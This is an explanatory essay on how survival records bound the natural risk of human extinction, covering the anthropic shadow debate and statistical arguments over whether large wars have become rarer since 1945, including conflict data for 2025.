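Winkler and colleagues describe a case in which using such a bound as an estimate was misleading. Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negative results. To work out how likely she was to be ill, her father needed the test's false positive rate. The Rule of Three put that rate at no more than three in 13,000. Using this upper bound as the rate gave a 1.8 percent chance that Casey was ill, whereas Winkler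 and colleagues' best estimate, one in 14,000, gave 5.3 percent. A cautious assumption about the test therefore understated the risk to the baby.

The natural extinction risk is very unlikely to be higher than one in 14,000 a year, but it could be much lower. Someone deciding whether natural or man-made dangers deserve more attention could easily make the same mistake here and use this upper limit as an estimate. That would exaggerate the natural risk, perhaps by a factor of a hundred or more, and make man-made risks look smaller by comparison.

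Toby Ord's figures show that an upper bound on natural risk can be much higher than the best estimate of it. *Summary of The Precipice*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that the survival record alone makes him extremely confident that the natural risk of extinction is below 0.34 percent a century. His best guess from that record is that the risk is below 0.05 percent, or one in 2,000, which is also the figure Laplace's rule gives. His overall estimate of natural risk for the next hundred years is one in 10,000, a fifth of that, because he also uses evidence about particular dangers, such as the asteroid surveys.

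### Dangers nobody has discovered

Adding up the probabilities of all known natural dangers is a more obvious way to estimate natural risk, but it could miss some because nobody can know whether the list is complete. Scientists learned only in the 1960s that a large asteroid may once have hit the Earth, and in the same decade they found the first signs of the bursts of energy that exploding stars give off. According to *Summary of The Precipice*, the discovery of new risks has not slowed down, and the causes of several mass extinctions are still unknown.

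The survival bound is calculated from how long humanity has survived, so it limits the total risk from all natural sources, including those nobody has thought of. If astronomers discover a new kind of stellar explosion next year, the bound will already include it, because humans have lived with that danger for 200,000 years. We would know more about what makes up the natural risk, but we would have no reason to raise the limit on the total.

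Humanity's long record of survival shows that natural dangers, including those we don't know about, can together pose only a small risk in any one century. At one in 87,000 a year, the risk over a hundred years is about one in 870.

### Other species and past catastrophes

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues compare their bound with four other kinds of evidence. If typical mammal species had lasted only 20,000 years, for example, it would be hard to believe that humans face a yearly risk below one in 87,000.

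The highest cited estimate for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about a one in 556,000 chance that a species dies out in a given year. Other estimates are lower, and one based on genetic family trees is only 0.023 per million, though some researchers reject that method. All of these are well within the bound of one in 87,000, so mammal species last much longer than they would at that level of risk. The highest estimate is above the bound of one in 870,000 from the genus *Homo*, however, which is another reason not to rely too heavily on that bound.

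Other species of hominin, the group that includes humans and their extinct relatives, have similarly long records of survival. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years and *Homo habilis* about 700,000. The median hominin species lasted about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. Our ancestors probably caused some of these extinctions, so even this record may not reflect natural risks alone.

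Mass extinctions are rarer still. Five major ones and 13 smaller ones have occurred in the past 541 million years, an average of about one every 30 million years.

The fourth comparison is with how often particular kinds of disaster happen. Asteroids at least five kilometres across hit the Earth about once every six million years, and the floods of lava that geologists have linked to mass extinctions happen about once every 32 million years. But eruptions that throw out more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material happen once every 17,000 years, according to one estimate. Humanity would almost certainly not have survived this long if every such eruption killed everyone.

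Humanity could probably survive most very large volcanic eruptions. The most severe eruption of the past two million years took place in Indonesia about 74,000 years ago. Some researchers think it left only a small number of humans alive, but archaeologists have found that communities in South Africa thrived before and after it. Most other great apes show no sign of a population crash at that time either.

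These comparisons are an easy test to pass, because the bound is so loose that a species could be ten times safer than it requires and still be fairly typical. Their main value is that they do not depend on our own survival. Only a species that has lasted long enough to study its past can calculate a bound like this, which could bias the result. The authors examine this problem with four models and think the bias is probably small. Evidence from mammals that died out millions of years ago is less likely to be biased in this way, because their fate has little to do with whether anyone is here to study them.

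The comparisons also suggest that the true natural risk is well below the bound. *Summary of The Precipice* notes that they may even overstate the risk, because a species can disappear from the fossil record by gradually evolving into a new one. Humans are also more widespread than most mammals and have technology that could help them survive a disaster.

### Where the bound stops

The bound covers only extinction. A natural disaster could also cause an existential catastrophe by leaving survivors who never rebuild civilization. The 200,000-year record of survival is much weaker evidence of safety from this outcome, because civilization did not exist for most of that time. Farming societies are roughly 10,000 years old. Applying the same formula to that period gives a bound of about one in 4,300 a year at a likelihood of 0.1, which is twenty times weaker than the bound on extinction.

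The more important restriction is that the risk must have stayed the same or fallen. If technology and a larger population have made people safer from drought or disease than their ancestors were, the true risk today is even further below the bound. But a risk that has risen can now exceed the bound, because Snyder-Beattie and colleagues show that when the hazard varies, their method limits only its average over the whole period. Suppose a new danger appeared eighty years ago and has carried a risk of 1 percent a year ever since. Averaged over 200,000 years, that is only one in 250,000 a year, which is well within the bound, although people living now face a risk of one in 100 a year.

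Some dangers are partly natural and partly man-made. A new disease may come from an animal, as diseases always have, but air travel can carry it to every continent. A government could mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack and retaliate. The bound is still somewhat useful for these dangers, because it shows how much human activity must have raised the risk for a higher estimate to be right. A claim that natural diseases now have a chance of more than one in 1,000 a year of wiping out humanity implies that modern conditions have made them at least 14 times as dangerous as the most cautious bound allows, and at least 870 times as dangerous as the most optimistic one does. The claim could be true, but it would need evidence about modern conditions, and most of the risk would come from human activity.

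The bound does not cover entirely new dangers. Laplace wrote that if somebody changes the coin at each throw, the past can shed no light on the future. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues offer "no similar guarantee" for risks that our ancestors did not face, such as human-caused climate change and nuclear or biological war.

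## Whether survivors can trust their own record

The bound of one in 87,000 a year comes from a record that contains no extinction, but anyone alive to examine the record would find none, whether the danger was tiny or enormous. If an asteroid had killed everyone 50,000 years ago, no one would be here to count the years. This is an *observation selection effect*, a bias that can arise because evidence is available only where observers exist to collect it. If the bias is large, humanity's 200,000 years of survival show much less about natural risks than they seem to.

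### The anthropic shadow

The astronomer Milan Ćirković tried to measure the bias. His paper *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) set out a model of a single disaster. *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), which he wrote with Sandberg and Bostrom, extended the model and gave the supposed bias its name.

In the model, P is the probability that a disaster, such as a gigantic volcanic eruption, happened during some stretch of the past. Q is the probability that humanity survives the disaster if it happens. Suppose P is 0.5 over a million years, Q is 0.1, and there are a thousand Earths. On 500 of them there is no eruption. The other 500 have one, and people survive on only 50. That leaves 550 Earths with people on them, and 50 of these, or one in 11, have an eruption in their past. The true probability was one in two, so survivors who estimate it from their own history will put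 it far too low.

In general, the chance that survivors find the disaster in their past is PQ/(1 − P + PQ). Ćirković and his co-authors divide the true probability P by this figure to get an overconfidence factor:

η = (1 − P + PQ)/Q

With P at 0.5 and Q at 0.1, η is 5.5. The deadlier the disaster, the larger η becomes. If humanity had a 1 percent chance of surviving the eruption, η would be about 50, and as Q approaches zero, η grows without limit. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that for events certain to kill everyone, "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

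According to "Anthropic Shadow", the record available to survivors probably understates the frequency of any hazard that could have destroyed our species or its ancestors, is still poorly understood, and is estimated mainly from traces on Earth. The paper's best example is very large eruptions. The bias is weaker for hazards that scientists can also study using evidence from beyond Earth. For example, astronomers can tell that a collision with a black hole is unlikely from what they know about the stars near the Sun, without relying on the fact that the Earth has never hit one.

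Ćirković and colleagues also plotted the known impact craters by size and age, and suggested that the absence of very large recent ones might illustrate the shadow. This is weak evidence, because giant impacts are so rare that the last few million years would probably contain none even if nobody's existence depended on their absence.

Selection could also have the opposite effect, making observers overestimate how common catastrophes are. The asteroid that hit the Earth about 65 million years ago helped clear the way for mammals, and Ćirković argues that a much smaller one would have prevented our existence as surely as a much larger one. If intelligent life usually needs a few such catastrophes, observers will find more of them in their own planet's past than an average planet has had.

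### A bound from the age of planets

The bias matters most in arguments about disasters that would leave no survivors. In 1983 Piet Hut and Martin Rees argued that particle colliders are safe because cosmic rays have hit the Earth and the Moon at higher energies for about 4.5 billion years without destroying either. One feared accident is vacuum decay, in which empty space would collapse into a different state and the collapse would spread at the speed of light, destroying everything it reached. Q, the chance of surviving this accident, is zero. Ćirković and colleagues say that Hut and Rees's argument should therefore give us no comfort, since every observer would find their planet intact however likely the accident was.

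Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, had already raised this problem and looked for evidence that does not depend on the Earth's survival. For most cosmic accidents, they found it in the survival of other planets. If planets tended to turn into black holes or lumps of exotic matter, some in our solar system should have done so by now, but every planet from Mercury to Neptune has lasted 4.6 billion years. This test does not work for vacuum decay, which travels as fast as light, so nobody can see it destroy another planet before it reaches them.

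Tegmark and Bostrom used the date of the Earth's formation to assess the risk of vacuum decay. A planet that forms late can have observers only if its region of space escaped destruction until then. If vacuum decay were frequent, nearly all observers would live on planets that formed early. The Earth formed rather late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. They used a model of how fast habitable planets form to calculate how likely a planet with observers would be to form this late at different rates of destruction. If sterilizing events were 2.5 billion years apart on average, the chance would be 5 percent. If they were 1.1 billion years apart, it would be 0.1 percent.

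They conclude, with 99.9 percent confidence, that such events happen at most about once in a billion years. According to a safety report they cite, nature produces the relevant collisions at least a thousand times as often as accelerators do, so the yearly risk from accelerators is at most one in a trillion.

This figure is far lower than the bounds on human extinction, but it applies only to natural events that would permanently sterilize a planet and to man-made events that have a more frequent natural counterpart. It does not cover nuclear war, an engineered disease, or an eruption that killed every human but spared the bacteria.

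### Thomas's reply

The philosopher Teruji Thomas thinks that there was never a bias to avoid. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues in three steps:

1. The fact that life has survived for so long is evidence that potentially deadly disasters are rare.
2. Given that life has survived, the number of past disasters is evidence for a true rate higher than the observed one, because survivors tend to have had unusually few disasters.
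3. These two effects cancel, so the observed rate is a good estimate of the true one after all.

In his view, people who believe in the shadow correct for survivors' unusually quiet histories and forget that survival is evidence too.

A formula in the 2010 paper makes it possible to check this with numbers. Let α be the chance of a disaster in each period and β the chance that a disaster kills everyone. The probability that people get through N periods and find k disasters in their past is

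C(N, k) × α^k × (1 − α)^(N − k) × (1 − β)^k

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to place k disasters in N periods. Suppose there have been ten periods and two disasters, each of which had an even chance of killing everyone. We want to know whether the true disaster rate is more likely to be 0.2 or 0.6 per period. The probability of surviving all N periods is (1 − αβ)^N, so we can separate what survival shows from what the number of disasters adds:

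| Evidence | Probability if the rate is 0.2 | Probability if the rate is 0.6 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| People survive all ten periods | 0.349 | 0.028 | 12.3 to 1 |
| They find two disasters, given that they survived | 0.217 | 0.094 | 2.3 to 1 |
| They survive and find two disasters | 0.0755 | 0.0027 | 28 to 1 |

The dispute is over whether to count survival as evidence or take it as given. If we count it as evidence, the record favours the lower disaster rate by 28 to 1, and the rate that fits best is one disaster in five periods. If we take it as given, the ratio falls to 2.3 to 1 and the best-fitting rate rises to one in three.

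A coin that landed heads twice in ten tosses would give the same ratio of 28 to 1 if we compared a 0.2 chance of heads with a 0.6 chance. The deadliness of the disasters doesn't affect the ratio. Once we know that there were two disasters, the chance that people survived both is a quarter whatever the disaster rate was, so survival provides no further evidence about the rate. Ćirković and colleagues themselves keep survival in the evidence when they use this formula to update beliefs about α and β. The result is highest where the disaster rate equals the observed frequency, so there is no underestimate to correct.

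Thomas explains that the factor of 5.5 measures how far the frequency of eruptions in survivors' records should fall below a chance we already know. If we know that the chance of an eruption is one in two, we should expect survivors to find eruptions in only one period out of 11. We have the reverse problem, because we know the frequency and want the chance.

If Q stays at 0.1 and we condition on survival, a record of one eruption in 11 periods is about four times as probable when the chance of an eruption per period is one in two as when it is one in 11. This is the effect that Ćirković and colleagues describe. But surviving all 11 periods is about 280 times as probable at the lower chance. The full record therefore favours one in 11 by about 72 to 1, and a longer record with the same frequency would favour it by more.

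If Thomas is right, Tegmark and Bostrom also didn't need to use planetary ages. He calculates that the 13.7 billion years since the Big Bang alone imply an average time between sterilizing events of at least 4.5 billion years, compared with their 2.5 billion at the same level of confidence.

### May we take survival as given?

The intuition behind the shadow comes from cases where a filter really does make evidence worthless. Suppose Sarah fishes with a net that has six-inch holes and catches only fish longer than six inches. She can't learn anything from her catch about the small fish in the pond.

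Thomas points out that the example works only because we assume the size of the holes has nothing to do with the fish. Suppose Sarah knows that somebody designed the net to catch every fish in the pond. Then the large holes are good evidence that there are no small fish, even though she still could not have caught one. So an observation can be informative even when it was impossible to observe anything else.

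He treats survivorship bias in the same way. A researcher who seeks out ten living centenarians on a Mediterranean diet learns nothing about the diet from the fact that none of them has had a fatal heart attack, because the researcher would have found living centenarians however bad the diet was. If the researcher had instead picked ten young people on the diet at random, and all of them had lived to 100, that would have been strong evidence about the diet. What humanity's survival shows depends on which of these cases is more like its situation.

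To answer that, Thomas imagines Jill, who lives on Mars and faces no risk from volcanoes on Earth. She studies Earth's history and could have found that an eruption had killed everyone, but she finds that life has survived for many generations while volcanoes erupted at a certain rate. It seems clear that she should treat that rate much as she would treat the results of coin tosses. Jack, who lives on Earth, has read the same history. The only relevant thing he knows and she doesn't is that he is Jack, and it is hard to see how that could be evidence about how often volcanoes erupt, so he can trust the record if she can.

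Others had reached a similar conclusion earlier. Crisford (2022), in *Against Anthropic Shadow*, describes a game of Russian roulette with two identical-looking guns, one that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000. A player picks one at random, pulls the trigger and survives. Players who keep the same gun for a second round survive both rounds about half the time, while those who switch survive both about once in a thousand games. If surviving the first round were no evidence about which gun the player had picked, because a dead player could not have noticed anything, the player would have no reason to prefer keeping it.

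A commenter on the post argued that people should take their own survival as given when calculating the odds, because they can see only the histories in which they survive, while an outside observer sees every possible history. He later withdrew the argument. It correctly describes what insiders can see, but it leads players to bad decisions about the guns. It would lead to equally bad decisions for people choosing between a planet with a quiet past and one they knew to be either more or less dangerous than their own.

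Thomas admits that one of his premises is open to dispute. Eruptions affect how many people ever live, and some theories hold that this changes what a person should infer from being alive at a particular time. Imagine someone with total amnesia who knows only that she is a person. If she learns which person she is, she should become more confident that there are few people, since she is more likely to be any given person when there are fewer of them. She therefore can't always expect eruptions at their ordinary chances both before and after learning who she is, and which one she should do matters. The doomsday argument, which infers from our place in history that humanity will probably end fairly soon, depends on the same choice.

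Thomas says we should match our expectations to known chances in normal circumstances, when we know who we are, and not worry about what follows for the amnesiac. This seems right, because otherwise nobody could work out the odds of a coin toss without first asking how the toss would affect the future population.

The argument for an anthropic shadow is more plausible if there are a great many inhabited planets, because a few will then last long enough to have observers at our stage of history, however frequent disasters are. Crisford found that he could rebuild the argument by also assuming that we should think of ourselves as a random sample from only those observers who live at the same point in their planet's history as we do. Our being at that point is then no evidence about the disaster rate.

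But "the same point" on another planet could mean several things. Crisford suggests 4.5 billion years after the planet formed, 3.7 billion years after life began, or 100,000 years after the first use of language, and there is no obvious reason to pick one. He also notes that Bostrom, who co-wrote the shadow paper, has elsewhere rejected anthropic arguments that depend on this kind of choice.

More standard assumptions do not give the same result. *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* (2023) argues this for the self-sampling assumption (SSA), which says we should reason as if we were a random member of some group of observers. In Rose's forum thread *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), which discusses a paper of the same name, a commenter called Trammell gives a simple test. The yearly risk of extinction on a planet is either 50 percent or zero, with equal probability at first. After the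 planet survives a year, ordinary updating lowers the probability of the dangerous hypothesis to one in three. Self-sampling gives the same answer, and so does its main rival, the self-indication assumption, which favours hypotheses with more observers.

Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, showed that the two assumptions diverge slightly when a second planet is added. In his version, where the risk is either 50 or 10 percent, they give the dangerous hypothesis probabilities of 0.385 and 0.357. Both are far below the 0.5 we would keep if survival were no evidence about the risk. Trammell attributed the difference between the two probabilities to the doomsday argument.

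In the same thread, the writer Scott Alexander raised a harder case. Most planets can't support life, yet we live on one that can, and nobody should infer from this that habitable planets are common. He asked why we may then infer from our survival that disasters are rare. Trammell answered that our long history is evidence that the Earth is safe, though it would be a mistake to conclude that other planets are too. Only the Earth's safety matters for a forecast about humanity.

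Alexander accepted that the anthropic shadow is not obviously real, but thought it might still hold under strange assumptions about which observers to count. Trammell doubted that anyone had ever defended the assumptions it would need. The case for the shadow therefore looks weak, though it depends on unsettled philosophical questions about self-location.

### How far the bound could move

The bound on natural extinction would be in little danger even if Thomas were wrong. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had taken the possible bias seriously and worked out how large it could be. They assumed that early humans had to pass some threshold, such as language, writing or science, before they could study their own past. Then they asked how probable a 200,000-year record would be at each extinction rate, given that humans lived to cross that threshold. They tried four models of how a species gets there:

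- A single lucky step, which has the same chance of happening every year.
- A single step that becomes more likely over time, for example because the population grows.
- Several steps that have to happen in order.
- A fixed waiting time, with no luck involved.

In the first model, the bias in these bounds stays below a factor of two, however rare the step is. If the step usually happens quickly, there is hardly any bias. If it is expected to take billions of years, the bound of one in 87,000 a year weakens to roughly one in 50,000, and the more cautious bound of one in 14,000 weakens to about one in 12,000.

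The limit exists because species in dangerous worlds rarely last long. Suppose that the yearly risk of extinction is one in 1,000 and the yearly chance of the crucial step is one in a million. Most species in that position die out before taking the step. The few that succeed nearly always do so early, after about 1,000 years on average, so their scientists would look back on a short history. A history of 200,000 years, like ours, would be very surprising even among these survivors. If two steps were needed, the typical history would be about 2,000 years, still far shorter than ours.

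The fixed waiting time removes this protection. If science always takes exactly 195,000 years to appear, every species that has scientists has survived at least that long, however dangerous its world. Only the last 5,000 years of our record would then count as evidence, and the bound would be about one in 2,200 a year. If the waiting time were the full 200,000 years, the record would contain no information about the extinction rate. The second and third models approach this result as early success becomes less likely.

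Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find a fixed waiting time implausible. At the yearly risk of one in 10,000 from the earlier example, humanity had only about a one in 485 million chance of lasting this long. (The paper prints one in 200 million, but the difference does not affect the argument.) If a species in such a dangerous world has even a one in a million chance of developing science unusually fast, say within 10,000 years, that is still far more likely than surviving as long as we have. Most scientists in dangerous worlds will then belong to young species, and our long history will again be evidence against a high risk. To explain that history by luck, one would have to be almost certain that science can't arrive early.

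The models with several steps depend on similarly confident assumptions. For a record as long as ours to be unsurprising at a yearly risk of one in 14,000, a model had to include 16 separate steps, with less than a one in a trillion chance of completing them all within 10,000 years.

Some archaeological evidence suggests that the timing was not fixed. Art, ornaments and finely made blades became widespread in Europe and western Asia about 45,000 years ago, but some communities in Africa were using pigments and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago. This shows that one important step came more than 100,000 years earlier in some places than in others. It can't show how quickly science might have arisen, because making ornaments is very different from dating fossils.

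Thomas goes further, arguing that even a fixed waiting time would leave the original bound unchanged. The correction takes it as given that humans lived long enough to become observers, then asks what a long record shows. But living that long is itself part of our evidence about the past, and it would have been very unlikely at a high extinction rate. When Thomas includes this evidence in the calculation, the correction cancels out and the bound returns to one in 87,000. The record would be worthless only if he were wrong to count survival as evidence and science had also needed almost exactly as long to develop as humanity has existed.

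## Rare and very large events: the record of war

A record with no extinctions can only set an upper limit on the risk of extinction. Wars, by contrast, have broken out in every generation, so researchers can ask directly whether they have become rarer or less deadly. This is still hard to answer, because a few enormous wars account for most of the deaths.

### The long peace

In 1986 the historian John Lewis Gaddis called the decades after the Second World War the "long peace". Wars had continued, but he was astonished that the United States and the Soviet Union had avoided all-out war for forty years, despite provocations that would probably have started one in an earlier age. Pinker built on this idea in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), which argues that many kinds of violence, including war, have declined.

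In *After the Hemoclysm*, Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel survey the debate that followed and point out that Pinker's main statistical critics do not dispute that battle deaths have fallen since 1945. The critics doubt that the risk of an enormous war has also fallen, because the world may have avoided one by luck.

### Richardson's two patterns

The critics draw on Lewis Fry Richardson, a physicist and meteorologist who collected statistics on wars fought between 1820 and 1945. He found one pattern in when wars start and another in how large they become.

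Wars start at random but at a steady average rate, a pattern statisticians call a Poisson process. The chance of a new war next year is the same whether the last one began a year ago or ten years ago, so a quiet decade neither makes a war overdue nor shows that the danger has passed.

The sizes of wars follow a power law, meaning the probability of a war killing x people is proportional to x^(−α), at least above some minimum size. The computer scientist Aaron Clauset fitted this formula to modern data and found an α of 1.53 for wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths. The share of these wars that reach a given size falls by a factor of only about 3.4 for each tenfold increase in size, so about 30 percent are at least ten times the minimum size, 9 percent a hundred times, and 2.6 percent a thousand times.

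This is a heavy-tailed distribution, in which rare, extreme events account for much of the total. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) illustrates the idea with people's heights. If the heights of Americans followed a power law with the same average as now, 180 million of them would be 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Measuring people in random order would produce a long run of tiny heights, then one large enough to change the average greatly.

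With an exponent of 1.53, wars in each tenfold band of sizes are 3.4 times rarer than wars in the band below but kill ten times as many people, so each band adds about three times as many deaths as the one before. In a pure power law, the sum grows without limit as larger bands are included, so there is no finite average. The same is true for any exponent of 2 or less. Real wars do have a finite average size, since they cannot kill more people than exist. But an average taken from a few decades of wars depends almost entirely on whether those decades included one of the largest wars.

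Richardson's model is also stationary, meaning that its underlying probabilities do not change over time. If wars follow it, any apparent trend in them is due to chance.

### How often luck produces a long peace

Clauset (2018), in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, tested whether the historical record could have come from a stationary process. He used the Correlates of War dataset, which lists 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. He called a war large if it was in the deadliest quarter, with at least 26,625 battle deaths. Nineteen large wars began between 1823 and 1939, or one every 6.2 years. Only five began between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years.

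His simplest simulation works like this:

1. Keep the years in which the 95 wars began.
2. Give each war a new size, drawn at random from the 95 real sizes.
3. Look for long peaceful or violent stretches in the resulting history.
4. Repeat this many times and count how often such stretches appear.

In Clauset's simulated histories, the chance that a war will be large never changes, so any long peace is luck. Of these histories, 62 percent contained a stretch of at least 64 years with five or fewer large wars. About 11 percent contained a stretch as violent as 1914 to 1939, when ten large wars began. Clauset concluded that neither the actual long peace nor the violence before it is unusual enough to show that anything changed.

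The 62 percent is the chance that luck produces a long peace somewhere in the record. The chance of one in the particular 64 years that began in 1940 is lower. At the average rate for the whole record, those years should have had about 8.5 large wars, and the chance of five or fewer was roughly 15 percent. At the rate before 1940, they should have had 10.4, and the chance was about 5 percent. These lower figures exaggerate the evidence for a change, because people singled out the postwar years after seeing how peaceful they were. Still, how surprising the five wars look depends on which question one asks and which rate one uses.

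Clauset also calculated how long the peace would have to last to become statistically significant, which by convention means that luck would produce a similar peace less than 5 percent of the time. If large wars kept starting every 12.8 years, the peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years. Even with no large wars after 2003, it would reach significance only a few decades sooner. If the risk has never changed, the chance of a war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War is 43 percent in any century.

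He finds it a "profound mystery" that wars could follow such a constant pattern while the world's population, its weapons and the number of states changed so much. One explanation he suggests is that wars became rarer among the European powers but more common in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia, and that the two changes happened to cancel out.

### Taleb's criticism and Pinker's reply

Cirillo and Taleb (2016), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, make a stronger criticism using data on the past 2,000 years. Standard methods for extreme events work best when there is no upper limit on size, but the world's population limits how many people a war can kill. They therefore convert the death tolls to a scale without a limit, estimate how common the largest conflicts are, and convert the results back. They find no trend in the time between large conflicts.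 A companion paper, *The Decline of Violent Conflicts*, calls the long peace thesis "statistically invalid" and concludes that the true average level of violence is higher than the historical record suggests.

A record of wars can understate their average size if it happens to include no very large ones. *Has War Really Declined since World War 2?* (Spagat and van Weezel, 2018) uses a dataset in which two of the 362 wars from 1800 through the Second World War were at least as large as the First World War. None of the 212 wars since then came anywhere near that size. If each had a two in 362 chance of becoming that large, the chance that none would was about 31 percent. (Spagat and van Weezel's slides give two thirds for almost the same calculation, apparently because they swapped the chance of no huge war with the chance of at least one.) An average estimated from those 212 wars would leave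 out the kind of war that causes most of the deaths.

Judged the same way as the eighty years without a collapse, the absence of a huge war since 1945 favours "huge wars have become impossible" over "nothing has changed" by only about 3 to 1. People have mistaken a lull for a trend before. In 1858 the historian Henry Thomas Buckle wrote that war was steadily declining as society progressed, but the First World War began 56 years later.

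Pinker replies to Taleb that *The Better Angels of Our Nature* describes a decline that has already happened and does not claim that a huge war can't happen again. The book explains Richardson's power law and says that a war killing 100 million people is extremely unlikely but "not astronomically unlikely". This is a good answer to anyone who thinks Pinker overlooked heavy tails. But a description of the past does not establish how probable an enormous war is now, so it gives little support to the claim that humanity is safer from one.

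Even if Cirillo and Taleb are right that the data provide no basis for claiming a trend, the risk may still have changed. Spagat and colleagues set their analysis aside because its dataset is not public and it does not test for a change at any particular date.

### Tests that find a change

Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, studied 95 interstate wars from the same source as Clauset and came to a different conclusion. Clauset had asked whether an unchanging process could produce so few large wars. Nygård, Hjort and Cunen looked for a change-point, a date at which the distribution of war sizes shifts, and found that the most likely date was 1950. Their method compares the wars before and after each possible date. It uses wars of all sizes, so a shift among small and medium-sized wars also counts as evidence.

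Nygård told Apollon, the University of Oslo's research magazine, that wars after the Korean War had killed a quarter as many people as wars before it. Hjort said in the same article that the break might instead have come in 1945 or at the end of the Vietnam War, but that the earlier and later wars clearly differed.

Hjort had tried a simpler version in a blog post for the University of Oslo. Using only the 51 wars above Clauset's threshold of 7,061 deaths, he found the sharpest break in 1965, with an exponent of 1.45 before and 1.93 after. With these exponents, about 11 percent of the earlier wars above the threshold would reach a million battle deaths, but only 1 percent of the later ones. The later exponent is still below 2, so even the distribution for the more peaceful period has no finite average.

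Hjort put the probability of such a large difference arising by chance at 0.7 percent. But he calculated this after picking the date where the difference was greatest, which makes a chance result look stronger than it is. When he tested for a change without fixing a date in advance, the result was not significant, and a version of the test designed to detect this kind of break gave a probability of 6 percent. He acknowledged these limits and called it "plausible" that the world had become more peaceful.

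Spagat and colleagues think the data are a bigger problem than the method. For most of the nineteenth century, the Correlates of War list of interstate wars includes only fighting between states that Britain or France recognised. It therefore lists no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913, and omits the Opium Wars and the American Civil War. This makes the nineteenth century look more peaceful than it was and hides some of the later decline.

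They used a newer dataset, Project Mars, which covers 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011, including civil wars in which organised armies fought each other. They used the rate at which wars began up to 1950 to predict how many would begin in the next 61 years. The table gives their results for all wars and for those above the median size. The last row uses their counts to apply the same method to the largest wars.

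| Soldiers killed in action | Wars expected in 1951–2011 at the earlier rate | Wars that began |
|---|---|---|
| Any number in the dataset | 82 | 49 |
| More than 4,178 | 40 | 28 |
| More than 100,000 | 4 | 4 |

The probability that the total number of wars would fall this much by chance is below one in 10,000. For wars above the median size, the probability is a little over 3 percent. The largest wars show no visible decline. Ten wars with more than 100,000 soldiers killed began in the 151 years to 1950, and four began in the next 61 years, which is almost exactly the same rate.

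The evidence for a decline is much stronger if we divide deaths by the world's population, and it then extends to wars that would kill several hundred thousand soldiers today. Clauset objects that this adjustment assumes that doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen deadlier. He also notes that dividing by the world's population nearly always produces an apparent decline because the population has grown so fast. Spagat and colleagues reply that we compare murder rates in the same way. India has more than 12 times as many murders as El Salvador, but a person in India is far less likely to be murdered.

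Both measures are useful. The population-adjusted one is better for estimating a person's chance of dying in battle or the share of humanity a war would kill. But it can fall just because the population grows, even if governments are as willing to start wars as before.

Counting only battle deaths causes further problems. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal argues that better military medicine now saves many soldiers who would once have died of their wounds, so recent wars look smaller than they would have in the past. Spagat and colleagues accept this but regard saving soldiers' lives as part of the decline. They add that battle deaths leave out disease, which used to kill far more people in wars. Project Mars gives roughly 100,000 soldiers killed in China's Taiping Rebellion, while estimates of all deaths in that war run into the tens of millions.

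### A trend too small to detect

Clauset's failure to find a change does not show that there was none. A test on a few rare events can easily miss a real improvement, just as a trial with twenty patients can miss a drug's benefit.

Spagat and colleagues measured how often their own test would miss a real decline in war by simulating worlds in which wars became less frequent after 1950. For wars above the median size, the test missed a 30 percent fall in frequency more than half the time. It usually missed a fall of 10 or 20 percent even when it included wars of every size. Clauset also says that the small number of large wars weakens his test. He concludes that any change since 1945 "cannot have been a dramatic shift", which does not rule out a moderate one.

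His own figures fit a moderate change fairly well. Before 1940, a large war began every 6.2 years on average. If that rate had then halved, we would expect about 5.2 large wars from 1940 to 2003, and there were five. If we give each hypothesis its best-fitting rate, the counts favour a halving over no change by about 3 to 1. If the two were equally likely to begin with, the probability of a halving is now about 77 percent, or somewhat less because the dividing date was chosen with hindsight. So a result that is not statistically significant can still make a decline more likely than not.

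History gives some further reason to believe in a change. Many historians of the Cold War treat the Korean War as a turning point. North Korea tried to conquer the South and failed, then American-led forces tried to take the North and failed, and both sides learned how much they could lose by trying to upset the status quo. Spagat and colleagues think this experience helped make the superpowers more cautious, and that United Nations peacekeeping and the end of most colonial wars later reduced violence.

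As with vaccination, knowing the causes helps a forecaster only while those causes still operate. Clauset warns that alliances can break up and democracies can become autocracies, and that efforts to reduce war may cause a backlash. Closer economic ties between countries, for example, may encourage nationalism, which makes war more likely.

### The wars of 2025

The newest figures are much worse than those available to Pinker in 2011. *UCDP* (2026), from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, reports 65 conflicts involving at least one state in 2025, the most since its records began in 1946. Eight of these were between states, compared with two in 2023. Thirteen conflicts each caused at least 1,000 battle deaths, the most since 1992. About 244,600 people died in organised violence of all kinds. *Conflict trends* (Rustad, 2026), a paper from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), uses the same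 programme's data but gives a total of more than 255,000.

Heavy tails affect these figures as well. The war between Russia and Ukraine killed at least 94,700 people in 2025, about 62 percent of the world's battle deaths. OPB's *Conflicts are on the rise globally, at the highest level since WWII* (2026) puts total deaths in 2024 at 187,000, and the total rose by 57,600 in 2025. But according to Rustad, deaths in deliberate attacks on civilians rose by even more, from 14,200 to 76,500, mainly because of massacres after a paramilitary force captured the Sudanese city of El Fasher. Without that increase, the world total would have fallen slightly.

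A single catastrophe affects the number of conflicts less than the number of deaths, so the rise in conflicts between states is probably the more worrying sign. But the count includes conflicts far too small for Clauset's dataset, and some are connected, such as Israel's conflicts with Iran and Syria.

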